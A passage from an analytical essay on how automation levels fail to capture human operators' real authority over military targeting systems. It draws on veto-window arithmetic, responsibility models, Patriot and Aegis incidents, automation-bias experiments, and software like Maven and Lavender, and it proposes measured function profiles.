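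| Coastal battery that fires at ships | 60 seconds | One a minute | 48 seconds | All, if they are evenly spaced |

The drones have the longest veto window but leave the operator the least time for each decision. They make 720 recommendations an hour, and she can check 144 of them. The other 576 attacks go ahead without a proper check. If 2 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, that is about 14 an hour, and she would catch about three of them even if her checks never failed.

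An average can also hide short periods when the operator cannot fully check every target. If five ships approach the coastal battery at once, the operator has time for two full checks before the windows close, and the battery fires at the other three ships without a full check.

The numbers are invented, and an experienced operator might spot some mistakes at a glance, but the three systems still give her very different chances to use her veto even though they are at the same level.

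The level does determine what happens to the decisions she has no time for. If the drones needed her approval (level 5), the 576 unchecked attacks would not happen unless she began approving them without looking. This difference in authority is a good reason to record the level.

### What a level leaves out

The coastal battery could change in at least six ways that affect its operator's authority without changing its level.

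| What the level leaves out | A change to the battery that stays at level 6 |
|---|---|
| Time to veto | Faster launch software cuts the window from 60 seconds to 15 |
| Decisions per operator | One operator takes over three batteries, which cuts her attention per decision from 48 seconds to 16 |
| Information independent of the machine | A camera breaks, and the operator can see only the software's label for each ship |
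| Who set the target criteria | The crew uses the manufacturer's definition of a hostile ship instead of the commander's |
| Area and duration | An order to guard one strait for an hour becomes an order to guard the whole coast for a week |
| Whether an action can be undone | A new missile can't be diverted after launch |

Somebody has to decide to switch the battery on, and the area and duration determine how many ships that decision exposes to a possible attack. If five ships an hour pass through the strait, leaving the battery on for an hour exposes five ships. If 40 ships an hour pass along the coast, leaving it on for a week exposes 6,720. The level for each attack is the same in both cases, but the person who gave the second order has delegated far more.

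The operator's extra time is of little use if she has no independent information. With a broken camera, she could stare at the label "hostile" for the full 48 seconds and learn nothing about whether it was correct. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built this problem into a mathematical model. They distinguish a person's role responsibility, the duties that an organisation assigns, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to what happens. The two can diverge for three reasons:

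- The person lacks the authority to do what the role requires.
- The person has the authority, but the system is too opaque or automated for them to use it.
- Chance or the surroundings leave the person's actions with little influence on the outcome.

The model uses information theory, which measures uncertainty, to estimate how much the person contributes on average. In a simplified example, software recommends an attack in half of all cases. If the operator always agrees, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the outcome, so she contributes nothing. If she reverses one in 20 recommendations to attack and one in 20 recommendations not to, her contribution by this measure is about 29 per cent, the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the recommendation is known.

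The calculation gives 29 per cent whether she reverses wrong recommendations or random ones, so a measure of influence can't show whether the influence does any good. Douer and Meyer also acknowledge that they assume stable conditions and full knowledge of the person and the machine, and that their model leaves out timing, which was the main problem in the example of the three vetoes.

They argue more generally that a policy of keeping "humans in the loop" can mislead, because people often contribute little even when they have major functions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which the responsibility predicted by theory was related both to people's measured contribution and to how responsible they felt. An operator with little influence may therefore know it, whatever responsibility the rules assign to her.

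### Two missile systems with the same modes

Crews can differ in how much authority they have in practice even when their equipment offers the same modes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles. It uses the comparison to study automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

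Both systems let the crew identify radar tracks by hand or leave that to the software. In one mode, the software picks out threats and the crew decides whether to engage them. Both systems also have an automatic mode that fires at any track meeting set criteria unless a person stops it. These last two modes are roughly levels 4 and 6 on the 2000 list.

The Army and the Navy used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics complained that crews were trained through rote drills instead of practice in judgement. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors worked to identify a track, and they could do so manually even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

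During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. One researcher they quote describes Patriot operators as "nominally in control". The crews had formal authority over the shot, but in practice the software's label seems to have determined whether they fired, because they had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

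A crew can also have effective authority and use it badly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. The passengers would have survived if the crew had relied more on the system.

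The comparison shows that crews can follow different practices with the same modes. It can't show which practice is safer, because it rests on a handful of disasters and doesn't count the engagements that went well. The 1991 manual is also weak evidence of how the Navy had trained the Vincennes crew three years earlier. Misplaced trust was not the only cause of the Patriot deaths. A 2005 Defense Science Board review found a chain of human and machine failures, and criticised the Patriot's displays and software as well as the way the Army operated it.

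### Pilots who kept the trigger

The experiment with pilots described earlier is a more controlled test of keeping the final decision with a person. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested 12 general and commercial aviation pilots with between just under 100 and 5,500 hours of flying experience. Besides targeting, they had to steer a simulated aircraft along a path and watch five lights and four gauges. In one six-minute trial the pilot controlled weapon release, and in another the computer did.

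Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in an average of 3.28 seconds when they controlled weapon release and 3.81 seconds when the computer did. Hancock suggests that they were slower under full automation because they had to keep watching the targeting display in case the computer fired at the wrong thing. Their workload ratings did not differ. The paper's text says that they stayed closer to the flight path under full automation, but this result needs some caution because the printed average errors (1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated trials) contradict it.

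Hancock concludes on performance grounds that pilots should keep control of the final release, but the results hardly justify this. Pilots responded half a second faster on one task, a difference that only just reached significance, and were less accurate on another.

In each automated trial of the experiment, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target. Under full automation, 11 of the 12 pilots seem to have noticed, since Hancock records only one failure to do so. Their good situation awareness gave them no authority over the shot, because the computer had already released the weapon.

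Keeping the release would at least have given the pilots the chance to stop it. It is unclear how often they used that chance, because Hancock reports only overall targeting scores for when they kept the release. Each trial had only one planted error, so the experiment could not have measured this precisely anyway.

### The same advice to different people

People also differ in how far they follow a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The task was close to level 4 throughout,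 because the adviser suggested one answer and the participant decided.

Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI and their familiarity and experience with it. They estimated that those with the lowest scores changed their answer after advice from the AI 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. They think that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overestimate it.

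These figures measure how often people changed their minds, including for the better. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is practically guessing has good reason to take advice, particularly from an adviser described as thoroughly tested. The survey shows that reliance varies at a single level of automation, but it is weak evidence about trained crews.

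In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public. (The paper also gives the lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which appear to be shares of all the easier trials with an AI, including those in which its advice was right.)

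Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the results, but say they cannot prove it, and the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy and took the test three years after the public, who came from nine countries. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds compared with 52 per cent for the public. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

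The paper's finding on the opposite error, algorithm aversion, is harder to accept. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. But it counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the 524 expected if it included every easier trial with an AI. In that case, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The figures therefore can't show how often people distrusted correct advice.

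Earlier surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow, as Kahn and colleagues summarise them, found that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how the services should use it. These attitudes and the results of the West Point experiment may not predict behaviour under pressure. The cadets in the experiment answered before they saw the advice, and no lives depended on their answers. An operator with a veto sees the machine's answer first, and the system goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

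### Software that works for a commander

All of these experiments, like the original scale, involved one person, one machine and a series of small decisions. Armies now also use software that sorts intelligence, ranks targets and assigns forces for a whole headquarters. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the American military uses to combine data and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps with 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

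Suppose similar software examines 1,000 objects and sends a commander a ranked list of 50 possible targets. She approves the first 40 one by one and then runs out of time. The level is 5 because she approved every strike. But she never saw the 950 objects the software discarded, and its ranking determined which ten targets she didn't reach. She could approve or reject only what the software proposed, so if it left out a rocket launcher that was about to fire, she was never asked to decide on it.

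The software might also assign 12 aircraft to the 40 targets and present the result as one plan. Her approval could count as one decision or 40, but the system is at level 5 in both cases. If she objects to one assignment, the software may have to change several others, and she may accept a doubtful strike because a new plan would take too long.

The ten-level list also refers to "the human" as if there were only one. In a headquarters, one officer may set the criteria for a target, an analyst may check the evidence, a lawyer may review the strike and a commander may approve it. The Defense Science Board's framework includes the question of whose decisions the software supports, but a single level doesn't show which of these people it applies to.

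The most important choice may be made long before any strike. Israel's Lavender software recommended suspected combatants in Gaza as targets. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think this was probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, whoever set the threshold held much of the effective authority. If the threshold allows one error in ten, a list of 1,000 names will contain about 100 wrong ones before an operator sees it.

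Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because standing procedures require it, the fault lies with senior officers, not with the operator's bias. Neither an experiment on individual bias nor an automation level assigned to the operator's approval would reveal this error.

### Why officials still want categories

Someone enforcing a law or a contract needs a quicker test than a study of every headquarters. A tester can easily check whether a weapon needs approval by presenting it with a target, withholding approval and seeing whether it fires. No comparably quick test shows whether an operator exercises the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Directive 3000.09 requires, and two competent inspectors could disagree about it. The directive's own categories depend on simpler questions, such as whether a person selects the target.

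Nominal authority also has practical effects. Because of it, an army knows whom to train and an operator knows that she may refuse. An operator with no means of stopping an attack can't use spare time or good information to stop one, as Hancock's pilots found. Effective power to decide therefore usually requires formal power, although formal power doesn't guarantee it.

Defenders can also cite the pooled experiments, which offer thin evidence that people cope worse with failures once a machine selects actions. That evidence gives some reason to leave the choice to people when a mistake would be irreversible and there is time to choose. The reason is much weaker for the ship's gun, where waiting for a person to choose could mean losing the ship.

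The danger is that an army will add a person only to satisfy the category. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame when a system fails, though they had little power to prevent the failure. The operator of the hypothetical drones could be one of them. Investigators would find that she had two minutes to veto the attack, but might not ask about the other 23 recommendations that arrived in that time.

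Some of the missing conditions are as easy to check as the level. A contract could require a veto window of at least 60 seconds, no more than one recommendation a minute for each operator, and a camera view that doesn't depend on the software's label. An inspector can time the window and count the recommendations. These requirements would rule out arrangements in which no operator could use their authority well, though they wouldn't prove that operators do so.

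A state that reports its weapons are at level 5 hasn't shown that it is taking the steps against automation bias that international documents call for. The Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train personnel to reduce the risk of this bias. A draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it.

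### A profile with measurements

An alternative is to describe each function separately and then measure what people do when the machine is wrong. For the invented drones, the result might look like this:

| Function | Who does it | What testers measure at the expected workload |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vehicles | Software, within an area and period set by a commander | Share of vehicles it misses |
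| Identifying them | Software; the operator can watch the video | Share of civilian vehicles it labels as military |
| Choosing which to attack | Software, unless the operator vetoes (level 6) | Share of wrong recommendations she stops, and share of right ones |
| Attacking | The drone, which can break off until five seconds before impact | Time between her order and the drone turning away |

"Level 6" covers only part of the third row. The full profile also shows where a mistake could start and how late someone could still correct it.

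Testers need both measurements in the third row. An operator who vetoes nothing may be inattentive, or her machine may have made no mistakes. To find out which, testers have to plant wrong recommendations. They also have to count the correct recommendations she stops, because an operator who vetoes half of all recommendations at random would stop half of the planted errors without judging any of them. If she stops 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones, she is telling them apart.

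Such tests need many planted errors. Even if crews stop all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could be nearly 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The uncertainty is greater if a few crews supply all 30 results. Testers also have to plant errors rarely enough that crews don't come to expect them, which makes the trials long and expensive.

Even a well-run trial may not predict what a crew will do in combat. The Vincennes crew made their mistake during a battle, under stress that an exercise can only partly reproduce. The choice of planted errors also matters, given the dispute over whether different kinds of automation failure affect people differently. Nobody seems to have compared armies or programmes that used such profiles with others that relied on levels, so the case for profiles rests on what they describe rather than on evidence that they reduce mistakes.

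A profile is also harder to use in a rule, because an official deciding whether to approve a weapon needs a minimum for each row. Setting those minimums is a policy judgement. The number of wrong attacks an operator should be able to stop depends on what the weapon does, who might be nearby and what happens if it doesn't fire.

The measurements also have to be repeated. A software update that doubles the rate of recommendations would cut the operator's time for each decision from four seconds to two, but the drones would remain at level 6 and every entry in the "who does it" column would stay the same.
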